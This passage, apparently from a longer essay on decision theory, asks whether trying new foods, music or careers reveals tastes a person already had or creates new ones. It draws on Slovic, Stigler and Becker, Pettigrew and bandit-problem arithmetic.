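The middle answer has a problem if a taste depends on the order of events. In the essay, the man ate escamoles before learning what they were. Suppose this order would leave him liking them at 6, but if he had heard about the larvae first, he would have gagged on the first mouthful and ended at −4. He would have had the same meal and the same information either way. There are then two facts about what he would like, one for each order, and neither is more his real taste than the other.

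One could treat the order most people go through as the proper one, but that seems to have little to do with him. Or one could choose the order he would approve of. One of the commenters took this line, saying that he wouldn't respect mind control that altered what he wanted, or take a potent drug just because he would value the feeling afterwards. That rules out some histories, but if the man has no objection to either hearing first or eating first, it doesn't settle which should come first. His approval may also depend on his history, since a man who gagged may come to think that gagging is the right response to larvae.

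There would be no problem if the difference wore off. The man who gagged might eat escamoles ten more times and also end up at 6, and then the order would affect only how long he took to get there. The escamoles story ends too early to rule this out. How far tastes converge could easily differ between eating larvae and a religious upbringing, so each case has to be investigated separately.

Even where tastes don't converge, the man can still plan, because he needs to know only how he would respond to each possible history, not his real taste for escamoles. If there is a 0.3 chance that the waiter will tell him about the larvae before he eats, ordering is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3. If he already knows what they are, the only possible outcome is −4, and he should order something else. Redescription is therefore compatible with path dependence as long as each possible history has a definite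 result, but the idea that he is finding out what he liked all along is not.

### Preferences made by the question

Psychologists have found that a preference can depend on something as small as how a question is asked, as well as on a history of meals. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews experiments in which people rank the same options differently when asked in different but equivalent ways. He concludes that people often construct a preference as they answer. He illustrates three views of values with an old joke about baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, as if values were like body temperature, which people read with some error. The second calls them as they are, as if people knew their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", as if people had no values until they were asked.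 Slovic thinks the experiments mostly support the third view.

Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered players pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average. When players chose between the two, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet.

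Slovic explains the reversal by saying that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people asked to choose focus more on the odds. In a later study, when some of the prizes were non-cash, such as a week of free cinema or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 per cent to 24 per cent. We would expect this if reversals come partly from matching a price to a sum of money.

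The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible objections to it, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, and designed an experiment to address them. They still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Both sides can cite that result. The traders may have discovered which bet they had preferred all along, or they may have learned from the penalties to give matching answers.

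These results do not apply directly to durian. The players knew exactly what a chip was worth and wanted more of them, and the question changed only how they traded off odds against winnings. Slovic has in mind important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as careers, homes and surgery. If the visitor says at the stall that she would probably like durian, she may well have made up that answer on the spot from whatever came to mind. But how she was asked will hardly affect how the fruit tastes to her a minute later.

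Someone choosing a career has a harder problem, because she can't settle her preference by sampling the options, as she could with food. She may rank law above teaching when she compares the two, but teaching above law when she rates each alone. Lichtenstein and Slovic say in *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection of papers, that people sometimes build a preference from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Simon (2008), summarising the research, reports that some people also change their preferences while they are deciding. Slovic's advice about public surveys would also help someone choosing a career. He says that since the answer will be constructed, one should build it carefully, like an architect, rather than dig for it like an archaeologist.

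But a preference that someone forms while answering a question may be gone the next day. A taste for opera that took ten years to form may be as firm as any preference gets, and the person may give the same answer however the question is asked. The experiments on gambles don't show that experience creates lasting tastes like this.

### Working toward a taste one does not have

Experienced long-distance runners tell beginners that they will often want to stay in when tired or when the weather is bad, but that their wants will eventually change. ArtsJournal's *Book diary May 19* (2022) gives this as an everyday example of cultivating a good addiction. A beginner probably won't like running for the first month, so the runners aren't asking her to find out whether she does.

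The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for working toward values that one doesn't yet fully hold. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet give a music lover's reason for listening to a symphony, because she doesn't care about it in that way. But she isn't there only for an easy grade, since it bothers her when her attention wanders. Callard says that the student acts on a provisional reason, knowing that she grasps it poorly and expecting a better one to replace it.

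Callard thinks that people rarely become parents or music lovers by a single decision, so she doesn't accept Paul's picture of a chooser who, before an experience, guesses what life will be like after it. A music student learns a little about what is good in music, comes to care a little more, and can then hear more. The student is never completely ignorant of music's value, but doesn't know it fully until late in the process.

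This view fits chilli, black coffee and running better than it fits the one-bite cases. It also suggests that the student learns mainly about the music. When she falls asleep in a quartet, she thinks she has missed something, not that she places a low value on quartets. The commenter on escamoles similarly said that someone who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing and not about his values.

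Aspiration is less help to someone who hasn't started. A school-leaver could aspire to love music, or medicine, or the army, and would have a provisional reason for each. The student in the class also can't be sure she will come to love music. If she gives up after a year of boredom, it isn't obvious whether she failed to reach something good or found out music wasn't for her.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

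Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would say that the student's tastes never change. They propose that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. People don't value concert tickets in themselves. They use tickets, time and skill to produce something they do value, which in this case is music appreciation. In a simplified notation, the model is

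U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

where M is music appreciation, Z is everything else the person enjoys, t is the time she gives to music and S is her skill at appreciating it. The third line gives her skill in period j, which depends on all the appreciation she has had before and on her education E. The function U stays the same throughout. It is a special case of a deeper utility function, with her skill doing the changing.

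Suppose an hour of listening produces one unit of appreciation for a novice and three for a practised listener. As she gains practice, the time she needs for each unit drops from an hour to twenty minutes. If this time is treated as a price, she consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. Whether she also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly she responds to the lower price. If she wants nine times as much appreciation, her listening time triples, but if she wants only twice as much, it falls by a third. Stigler and Becker expected readers to be surprised that people devote more and more time to music because their demand for appreciation is sensitive to price.

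Their account explains why a sensible person would sit through dull concerts. Early listening produces both present appreciation and future skill, so it can be worthwhile even when the present appreciation is small. The model also implies that people will invest less late in life, when they have fewer years left to use the skill. It fits an unpleasant start less well. In the second equation every extra hour yields some extra appreciation, so a beginner who suffers through her first opera must also be producing something the model leaves out, such as boredom. Critics are suspicious because boredom would be so easy to add.

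If Stigler and Becker were right, the durian visitor would have the same basic tastes as the man at the next stall, and she would need to ask only how much practice he had had. They say that the thesis can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. They also admit that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is the kind of explanation the visitor needs.

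In their short book *Preference Change*, which has the same title as the turmeric paper, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. A person who learns that the ticket in someone's left hand is the winning one will start to prefer it, but only because she already preferred winning. A fundamental preference has no further preference behind it, and they argue that these change too. For example, an outgoing man learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and he stops enjoying company. The news causes this change without giving him a reason to dislike parties.

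Strohmaier and Messerli accept that it is too easy to explain any puzzle by saying that someone's tastes changed. But to keep tastes fixed, an economist has to add hidden goods such as "euphoria" or "social distinction", along with assumptions about how people respond to their price, and at some point a change of taste becomes the simpler explanation. They also report an objection by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List that, for every change of taste to count as learning, a person would need beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely divided options.

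### What could tell discovery from change

A comment under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that someone's values have changed if a single set of values describes their record of rewards no more briefly than two sets do. Suppose a man dislikes his first ten spicy meals and likes his next ten. If one fixed chance of liking a meal has to cover all twenty, it can only be one half, and recording the meals takes about twenty yes-or-no answers. With one set of values for before and another for after, the record only has to say when the switch came and in which direction, which takes about five. But "dislikes chilli for ten meals and likes it after that" is just as brief, and a defender of fixed tastes will call it one set of values. The test can therefore show that his response changed, but it can't rule out a fixed taste underneath.

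There is a worse difficulty, which a standard piece of probability theory brings out. Imagine a newcomer to music who spends each evening at either the opera or a jazz club. On the discovery story, she has a fixed leaning toward opera, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows, and she picks opera with that probability every evening. All values of the leaning are equally likely at the start. On the other story she has no leaning at all to begin with, and each evening she spends at one makes her likelier to choose it again. After k operas in n evenings, her chance of choosing opera next is

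(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Mathematicians know this second process as Pólya's urn. On either story, the probability of any particular sequence of n evenings with k operas in it is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The second story gives the sequence opera, opera, jazz a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does the first. The two stories give every sequence the same probability, so a diary of her evenings, however long, could not be evidence for one over the other. In both, her habits wander for a while and then settle, and she may well feel that she has found out what she likes.

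Telling the two stories apart requires an intervention. Suppose a friend tosses a coin for each of many newcomers to decide whether to take them to five operas or five jazz nights. If experience makes the taste, the opera group will choose opera next with probability 6/7 and the jazz group with probability 1/7. If the leanings were there beforehand, both groups will choose opera about half the time. In the first case, a friend or a concert recommendation app that picks the early evenings helps to form the taste.

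Real newcomers would complicate the experiment, because they also learn by trying. Someone already disposed to love opera might never have gone without the friend, and would choose it afterwards because she had discovered that she loves it. People who already know both kinds of music well would be better subjects. A woman who has freely spent ten evenings at each has a chance of 11/22, or one half, of choosing opera next. Five more operas at her friend's insistence would raise that chance to 16/27, about 0.59, if exposure shapes her taste, but would leave it unchanged if exposure only informs her and she has nothing more to learn. The difference is small, so the experiment would need many people. Ten evenings may also be too few to know opera well, in which case learning could still explain the shift.

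Stigler and Becker could attribute a shift in any of these groups to skill. But their account implies, testably, that people whose liking grows should also be getting better at something. A listener should follow the plot more easily, or tell one soprano from another. Frequent coffee drinkers do seem to taste more in their coffee. Chilli fits less well, since a duller burn doesn't seem to be the main reason people come to like it. The clearest cases against skill would be people who lose a liking but keep the ability. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who become vegetarian for their health, miss bacon at first, and after a while stop wanting it, apparently without having learned anything new about bacon. If such a person could still pick out the best bacon by smell but didn't care for it, it would be strained to say that she had run down her stock of bacon appreciation.

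Strohmaier and Messerli add evidence about the brain to the evidence from choices. Heroin interferes with the normal working of the nervous system, and pregnancy and growing up may well alter the brain too. If preferences are brain states, as Strohmaier and Messerli assume, a known physical cause makes it more plausible that a person's taste changed than that they discovered a taste they already had, even when a fixed-taste model fits the behaviour equally well. This supports the view that parenthood changes preferences, which Paul's critics were already inclined to grant. It gives less support to a change of taste in the case of durian, because one mouthful alters the brain so little that a person who likes it was probably already disposed to like it.

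## Whether present and future tastes can be measured on one scale

Suppose a woman is about to start a year-long music course. She must choose now between an evening at the opera and one at her local pub after the course ends, because the opera house and the pub's back room both sell out a year ahead. There is a 0.4 chance that by then she will have come to love opera, and would score the opera at 1 and the pub at 0. There is a 0.6 chance that she won't have, and the scores will be reversed. The pub has an expected utility of 0.6 and the opera 0.4, so it seems she should book the pub.

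But the two 1s come from different utility functions, and she has no reason yet to think they stand for the same amount. If a good evening would mean twice as much to her once she loved opera, she should score the opera at 2 in that case. Its expected utility is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and she should book the opera. Neither her probabilities nor her ranking of the two evenings under each taste has changed.

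Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains the usual way to assign utilities. A person gives any number she likes to the worst outcome and any larger number to the best. To score something in between, she finds a gamble between the worst and the best that she considers exactly as good. Suppose the worst scores 0 and the best scores 10. If she values dinner out the same as a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, dinner scores 7.5. The gambles determine every score except the two she chose at the start, so her zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Pettigrew compares averaging two selves' utilities without a common scale to averaging northern temperatures in Celsius with southern ones in Fahrenheit.

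In the opera example, only the unit matters, because adding 5 to both of the opera-lover's scores would raise the opera and the pub equally, by 0.4 × 5 = 2. If k is the size of the opera-lover's unit relative to the other one, the opera wins when 0.4k is greater than 0.6, or when k is above 1.5. She therefore doesn't need an exact figure for k. If she were 90 per cent sure of coming to love opera, k would only have to be above one ninth, so even a very rough comparison would be enough.

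The durian visitor didn't have this problem, because her scores for everything except durian are the same whether or not she likes it. She scores vanilla at 2 and walking past at 0 either way, and two shared scores are enough to fix a zero and a unit. Shared scores are harder to find when a new taste changes how someone feels about the rest of her life.

### When both tastes are known

The problem of scale remains even if someone knows exactly what her future tastes will be. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes an artist who can go to art school or business school. Art school will leave him a struggling artist with the preferences he has now. Business school will turn him into a successful banker who wants to win at high finance and cares nothing for art. On a scale from the worst combination of career and preferences (0) to the best (1), he now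 scores the struggling artist's life at 0.8 and the banker's at 0.3. But if he became the banker, he would score the banker's life at 1.

Suppose a man is choosing between art school and business school. By his present preferences, art school scores 0.8 and business school 0.3. But the banker he would become after business school would score his own life at 1, while the artist he would become after art school would score his at 0.8. The banker's 1 means only that he ranks no life higher. If both scales have the same zero and the banker's unit is worth 0.7 of the artist's, the banker's life is worth 0.7 on the artist's scale. Art school then scores higher whether we use his present preferences or those of his future selves.

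The artist therefore needs a common scale and has to decide whose scores to use, and more information about banking will solve neither problem. Sebo and Paul (2019) raise the second problem in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, where they ask whether a rational chooser should rely only on her present preferences or defer in part to those she foresees having. Voorhoeve, who is looking for a measure of welfare that a state could use, finds relying on either set alone unattractive. Using only the present preferences means judging the banker's life by values he no longer holds, while using only the later ones ignores the artist's interest in what sort of person he becomes.

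### One function underneath both tastes

A deeper utility function would supply a common scale, provided that we can say what it measures. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to deliver one of them on Friday. This person should ask for the chocolate, because they value the pleasure of eating on both days and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, said he didn't want to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke depends on his judging broccoli he would eat in the future by his present dislike of it.

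This works well for food, but it is harder to say what stays constant when someone's values change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects police work to make her value conformity much more. She doesn't value pleasure above all else, so the deeper function would have to measure something like how much she has of what she endorses at each moment. One could then add up these amounts over each career.

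Pettigrew thinks such a sum gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one, Chinara would care a great deal about having written a novel while she was writing it, but would stop caring once it was finished. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so writing the novel adds nothing to her total. Yet it hardly seems irrational for her to write it. The sum would also require Aneri to accept any change in her values, however drastic, if her new values would be slightly better satisfied than her present ones. Someone who would always accept such a change doesn't seem to care very much about what she values now.

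### Equal ranges and equal variances

Another approach sets the scale by a formula. The zero-one rule puts each function's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, so that every taste has the same range. If the opera and the pub are the best and worst outcomes, the rule leaves the original scores unchanged and the woman books the pub.

Pettigrew objects to the rule with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining new horrors. Suppose that Michael's worst outcome scores 0, his best scores 1, and a lemon ice cream is halfway between them at 0.5. If he then imagines something so terrible that the distance from worst to best doubles, the ice cream scores 0.75, even though he doesn't want it any more than before. The rule is also awkward for acquired tastes. Some people learn to love music because they hope that the best things in their lives will become better, but the rule makes that impossible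 by definition, since the best outcome scores 1 both before and after they acquire the taste.

One could instead rescale the functions so that their scores have equal variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the woman lists ten ways to spend an evening. As an opera-lover, she would score the opera at 1 and the other nine at 0. Without that taste, she would score five of them, including the pub, at 1 and the other five, including the opera, at 0. The ranges are equal, but the variances are 0.09 and 0.25. She can equalise them by multiplying the opera-lover's scores by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The opera is then worth 0.4 × 1.67 ≈ 0.67, more than the pub's 0.6.

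If only the opera and the pub were on her list, the variances would already be equal and the pub would win. Her choice therefore depends on eight other evenings that she isn't considering, and on whether she counts two similar restaurants as one option or two. Both rules are impartial, because neither taste can gain influence merely from the numbers she happened to write down. But they achieve this by stipulating that the tastes are equally strong in some respect, when she wants to find out how strong each would be.

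### Letting the present self decide

Perhaps the agent can compare her present and future tastes herself. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people can imagine themselves in someone else's position and rank combinations of a person and an outcome. She might compare being an opera-lover at the opera with being a pub-lover in the pub, and say which gambles between such combinations she would accept. Her answers would define a single utility function that puts both tastes on one scale.

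In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine this proposal as a way of comparing different people's well-being. In their example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. If Makena also has a preference between being herself eating meat and being Laurence eating fish, that preference is already a comparison of how well off they are. Greaves and Lederman think that such preferences make sense, but that a theory on which well-being consists in getting what one prefers can't safely rely on them. Such a theory would have to override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons unsettled, or include an implausible account of how preferences make a life good. They also doubt Harsanyi's claim that all rational, fully informed people would make the same comparisons.

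Someone comparing only her own possible selves doesn't need other people to agree with her, but she does need to understand those selves. Pettigrew doubts that he could judge whether losing his job now would be better or worse than being a parent whose child loses their job. Paul would say that nobody can judge this before becoming a parent. A slightly different taste in evenings out is easier to imagine, so the method is most reliable for small changes, where mistakes matter least.

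Even someone who understood her future self perfectly might confuse how strong her future preferences would be with how good she now thinks that life is. Voorhoeve's artist could accept that he would care more about banking than he now cares about art, and still rank the banker's life lower because he thinks it a worse way to live. His 0.3 therefore doesn't measure how strong the banker's preferences would be. Letting his present ranking decide would settle the choice, but the banker's enthusiasm would then count only as far as the artist approves of it.

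The present self might also favour change. Pettigrew describes a man who currently prefers to remain child-free but would like to be someone who prefers parenthood. He could let this second preference decide, but preferences about preferences can change too. A woman might be content to prefer a child-free life today and, once she is a mother, be equally content to prefer motherhood. Her present and future second-order preferences would then conflict, as her first-order ones do.

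### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* suggests that which self to consult depends on what is at stake. Suppose someone who loves Disney's water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but knows he will have lost interest by then. He should keep the money, because only the self who goes on the holiday matters. Now suppose he can choose today the immigration policy his country will adopt in 20 years, and he expects to have become illiberal by then. He should still choose a liberal policy, since he thinks his later view will be mistaken. If he has to choose between a lifelong friendship and a dream job abroad, both his present and later values seem to count, and it matters how long he will hold each.

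In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and takes a weighted average of their utilities. Aneri currently scores the police at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to score the police at 10 and conservation at 1. If she chooses conservation, her scores won't change. Suppose that she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her future self the rest. The two careers are then worth

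Police: 3α + 10(1 − α)

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

so she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

This result depends heavily on the scale. If the police officer's unit is really half as large, the 10 becomes 5, and conservation scores higher whenever her present self has any weight. The zero point also matters here, though it didn't for the opera. Adding 4 to both of the police officer's scores leaves her preferences unchanged but raises the threshold for α from 5/7 to 9/11. The extra 4 counts only towards the police career, because she will never have the police officer's values if she chooses conservation.

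Pettigrew looks for a way to fix both the zero and the unit. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed comparing rival moral theories by finding outcomes that have the same value under each, much as the durian visitor can use vanilla. Aneri can't use chocolate ice cream this way, even if it means the same to her as ever, because a full description of any outcome includes her job and how much she has to conform. A change in how she values conformity therefore changes her score for every such outcome, including those with ice cream.

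His own solution is to compare differences between scores, so the agent never has to say how strong a desire is in absolute terms. Suppose the woman on the music course now scores an evening at home at 0, the opera at 0 and the pub at 1. She might judge that if she came to love opera, her score for it would rise by exactly as much as the pub now beats staying at home, and her score for the pub would fall by the same amount. On her present scale, her later scores are then 1 for the opera and 0 for the pub, and she should book the pub. If she judged that her score for the opera would rise by twice as much, she should book the opera.

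This is probably the most practical of the proposals, but it requires someone to compare feelings across a change. Pettigrew thinks a later self could do this because she remembers her earlier one. But the woman has to decide before that later self exists, so she would have to imagine the change or rely on people who have already come to love opera, and they may misremember how much they used to enjoy the pub. Randell adds that the gamble method goes wrong for experiences people value partly for their risk. A guaranteed ascent is a different experience from the one a mountaineer wants, so her choices between sure things and gambles don't measure the value of the climb.

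Even with a common scale, Aneri needs a value for α. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew compares the present self to an office-holder who will soon be replaced. He thinks she should give some weight to the selves who will live with her decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for her, but he doesn't say exactly how much. In the book, he favours giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one.

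Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory leaves too much open. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit 10 per cent of his pension to charity, although he knows that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving extra weight to his present self supports committing the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, yet it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to the better values she will have later. Pettigrew's theory permits either answer, because it requires only that the weights add up to one. Burri nonetheless recommends the book, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

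### A regress about the rule

None of these rules is obviously correct, so the woman on the music course might be unsure which to use. She cares about how to weigh her possible tastes, which suggests that the rule is part of her utility function. But she is uncertain about that function. If she assigns probabilities to several rules, she needs another rule for combining them, and she may be uncertain about that one too.

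The opera example shows that the uncertainty need not matter less at each step, so her answers may not settle down. Suppose she thinks the opera-lover's unit is equally likely to be the same size as the pub-lover's or twice as large. Measured in the pub-lover's units, it averages 1.5, so the opera is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which ties with the pub. Measured in the opera-lover's units, the pub-lover's unit is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. The pub is then worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and beats the opera, which is worth 0.4. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations. To choose between them, she would need another comparison of the two units, which is what she was trying to work out.

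One could reply that a utility function records only someone's preferences among outcomes and gambles, so it needn't contain a rule for weighing itself against other functions. The agent worked out her possible tastes by reflecting on what matters to her, and she can compare them in the same way. This stops the regress if she reaches a firm preference, for instance between a gamble that might make her an opera-lover at the opera and one that might make her a pub-lover in the pub. But then her present self has decided, with the drawbacks described above. Pettigrew thinks that few people have preferences above the third level, which he illustrates with a man who wishes he preferred Handel to television talent shows but hates himself for the snobbery of that wish. The regress may therefore be short in practice, but someone who has no further opinions may still have no way to compare her possible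 tastes.

### Which views need a common scale

Treating an untried taste as an ordinary unknown requires a common scale when the possible tastes favour different options. Even after redescription, scores under one possible taste must be comparable with scores under another. The units don't matter if every possible taste favours the same option.

People who rely on others' experience need a scale for the same reason, and sometimes also to compare how strongly different people feel. If seven in ten newcomers came to love opera, the woman can estimate her own chance of loving it without making that comparison. But if those who came to love it rate their evenings at 90 out of 100 and regulars at the pub rate theirs at 60, she can use the ratings as utilities only if 30 points mean the same to both groups.

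Paul's view can partly do without a common scale, because it doesn't average over tastes that a person can't yet value. Levi's rule, which Collins borrowed to describe the neophobic visitor, permits any option that is best on at least one utility function. The rule compares options only within each function, so doubling the opera-lover's unit doesn't change which options are permitted, and the woman may book either evening. But if she then chooses cautiously by comparing the worst that could happen at the opera with the worst at the pub, she needs a common scale again, because those two scores come from different functions.

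The problem of finding a common scale also remains if there is not yet a taste to know. The man who would score escamoles at 6 or −4, depending on what he heard first, can average those scores only if they share a scale. Stigler and Becker assume a common scale by keeping the utility function fixed. Callard's music student may not need one, because she isn't adding up the satisfactions of her present and future selves. But a school-leaver who could aspire to either music or medicine still has to compare the two.

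## When trying a thing reveals the taste, and when it does not

The visitor could eat some durian instead of trying to predict whether she will like it. People are poor at predicting how their own liking will change, so she may well learn more from one bite than from a day of asking around. Tasting it also removes the problem of scale for this one fruit, since she can compare durian with vanilla after eating both. But trying something has drawbacks, and for some tastes the first trial gives the wrong answer.

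### What a scoop is worth as an experiment

In the ice-cream example, a durian scoop is worth 10 to the visitor if she likes it and −8 if she doesn't, while vanilla is worth 2. If she is buying only one scoop, she should order durian only if the probability that she will like it is at least about 0.56. But if she is staying for ten days, will buy a scoop every day, and can tell from one scoop whether she likes durian, then ordering it on the first day also shows her what to order on the other nine.

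She faces a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options of unknown payoff, in which one learns about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler in front of several machines doesn't know which pays best and has to spend coins to find out. If the visitor will buy n scoops and her probability of liking durian is p, starting with durian is worth

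(18p − 8) + (n − 1) × (10p + 2(1 − p))

The first part is the first scoop. The second part is the remaining scoops, which will be durian if she liked it and vanilla if she didn't. The total is greater than the 2n she would get from vanilla alone when

p > 10 / (8n + 10)

The minimum probability of liking the flavour that justifies trying it is 0.56 for one scoop, 0.38 for two, and 0.11 for ten. In the ten-scoop case, a visitor who thinks she has only a one in five chance of liking durian should still order it on her first day.

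The value of information is how much better someone expects to do by deciding with it than without it. In the single-scoop example, the visitor has a 0.5 probability of liking durian. If she could find out for certain before ordering, she would order durian half the time and vanilla half the time, for an average of 6 instead of 2, so the answer is worth 4 to her. The free spoonful described earlier is less reliable and is worth 1.7. If she liked vanilla so much that she would order it whatever she learned, neither would be worth anything.

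In this literature, regret is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the visitor dislikes durian, trying it once gives her a regret of 10, however long she stays. If she would have liked it and never tries it, she loses 8 a day, or 80 over the ten days. This is why she should explore more at the start of a long stay than near the end.

Even someone with unlimited time may reasonably leave things untried if she cares less about later days than about earlier ones. Suppose each day matters nine tenths as much to the visitor as the day before, and her probability of liking durian is 0.05. Compared with eating vanilla, trying durian would make her first day worse by 9.1 on average and all the later days together better by only 3.6. She therefore never tries it, though one in twenty visitors like her would have loved it. Brezzi and Lai proved in 2000 that discounting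 the future leaves learning incomplete in bandit problems, as Delaney and colleagues note.

### Thirty occasions with an unpleasant start

These calculations assume that the first scoop shows what later scoops would be like. An acquired taste breaks that assumption. Suppose a woman has 30 occasions on which to eat either vanilla, which gives her 1 each time, or a new food. The new food gives −3 for each of the first six servings. After that, with probability p, she has acquired the taste and gets 5 from every serving. Otherwise she goes back to vanilla. If she eats all six, she can expect

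−18 + 120p + 24(1 − p) = 6 + 96p

If she begins, she will end with 102 if she acquires the taste and 6 if she doesn't. Choosing vanilla throughout gives her 30, so she should begin if p, the probability that she acquires the taste, is above 0.25.

Someone who judges the food by its first serving will return to vanilla at once and end with −3 + 29 = 26. That is less than she would have had if she had never tried the food, and 76 less than she would have had by persisting if she could acquire the taste. The −3 accurately measured how much she disliked the food that day, but she was wrong to use it to predict how much she would like the thirtieth serving.

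If there are n occasions instead of 30, the condition becomes p > 6/(n − 6). With a hundred occasions, a probability of 0.07 is enough. With twelve or fewer, she shouldn't begin even if she is certain to acquire the taste, because she would have too little time to enjoy it.

The worst plan is to give up late. A woman who stops after five servings ends with −15 + 25 = 10, having endured most of the unpleasant servings without coming to like the food. If she was right to begin, she has more reason to continue after each serving, because fewer unpleasant ones remain. After three servings, a 0.125 probability of coming to like the food would justify continuing, and after five, about 0.04 would. Stopping partway makes sense only if she learns something from the early servings about whether she will come to like the food. For instance, people who will come to like it might usually find the fourth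 serving less unpleasant than the first.

An onlooker can also misread the woman's choices. If he sees her try the new food once and then choose vanilla 29 times, he can tell that she prefers vanilla for now. He can't tell whether she could acquire the taste for the new food, because she would have stopped after one serving either way, but he will naturally assume that she already knows both. If she does persist, he may make the opposite mistake and take six servings she dislikes as a sign that she likes the new food.

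### How many servings it takes

The figure of six servings was invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the unpleasant start lasts k of the 30 servings, she needs p to be above k/(30 − k), which is 0.5 for ten servings and about 0.88 for fourteen. For fifteen or more, no probability is high enough.

In a trial that Jane Wardle and colleagues published in 2003, parents of children aged two to six offered their child a taste of one unpopular vegetable every day for fourteen days. The children's liking for the vegetable, and the amount they ate, rose more than in families who received only a leaflet and nutritional advice, or nothing. The trial doesn't show when in those fourteen days the liking began. The children also took small tastes, which were presumably less unpleasant than whole servings. Their parents kept offering the vegetable, and a child who decided alone would probably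 have stopped after the first day.

Adults often acquire a taste by starting with small amounts. Rozin and Schiller, who studied chilli eaters in a Mexican village and in the United States, concluded in 1980 that gradually increasing the chilli in someone's food is enough to produce a liking. They found little sign that years of eating chilli had weakened the burn, so they thought that people come to enjoy the same burn that first put them off. A beginner can therefore learn fairly accurately from her first mouthful how chilli feels and still misjudge whether she will come to like it.

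Starting with milder dishes also makes the experiment less unpleasant. If they changed the value of each of the six early servings from −3 to −1, the woman with 30 occasions would need a probability of only 0.125 to begin, half the earlier figure. This assumes that mild dishes work as quickly as hot ones. In the small British study described earlier, liking rose for both strengths over five weekly meals. That gives the assumption some support, but five meals can't show how long a reluctant eater would need.

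### Tastes that people never discover

In the early version of their theory, Delaney and colleagues imagined a consumer, Alice, who never buys a food she expects to dislike. They concluded that people are least likely to discover their tastes for goods they rarely encounter, goods they initially believe to be distasteful, and goods that differ most from what they expect.

In a later version, Delaney and colleagues made Alice fully forward-looking, so that she will give up some enjoyment today to find out what she likes. She still doesn't learn everything, because they assume that a trial has a minimum size, which they call a nibble. If a speck of food were enough, Alice could sample everything and give up almost nothing. But nobody finds out whether they like apples from a speck of apple, and while Alice eats a whole nibble of something new, she forgoes the best thing she could have had instead.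 She therefore never tries a good if she would give up more than she expects to gain.

*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) derives that people learn least about their tastes when they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or short-lived. They are least likely to learn about goods that are rare or expensive, come only in large quantities, or make a bad first impression. A consumer's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would like best. An economist who sees her buy the same things every week can't conclude that she knows her own tastes, because she may just have stopped trying other goods.

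Delaney and colleagues tested these ideas in an online experiment that 646 people completed. Each person played a shopping game with ten invented fruits and bread. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points, while the fruits were worth between 50 and 80 points, with different values for each player. The points converted into money. Players saw a rough guess of each fruit's value, which could be off by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others. In each round, the program offered a random selection of fruits, and players could buy three or six units of food in all. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value for the rest of the game.

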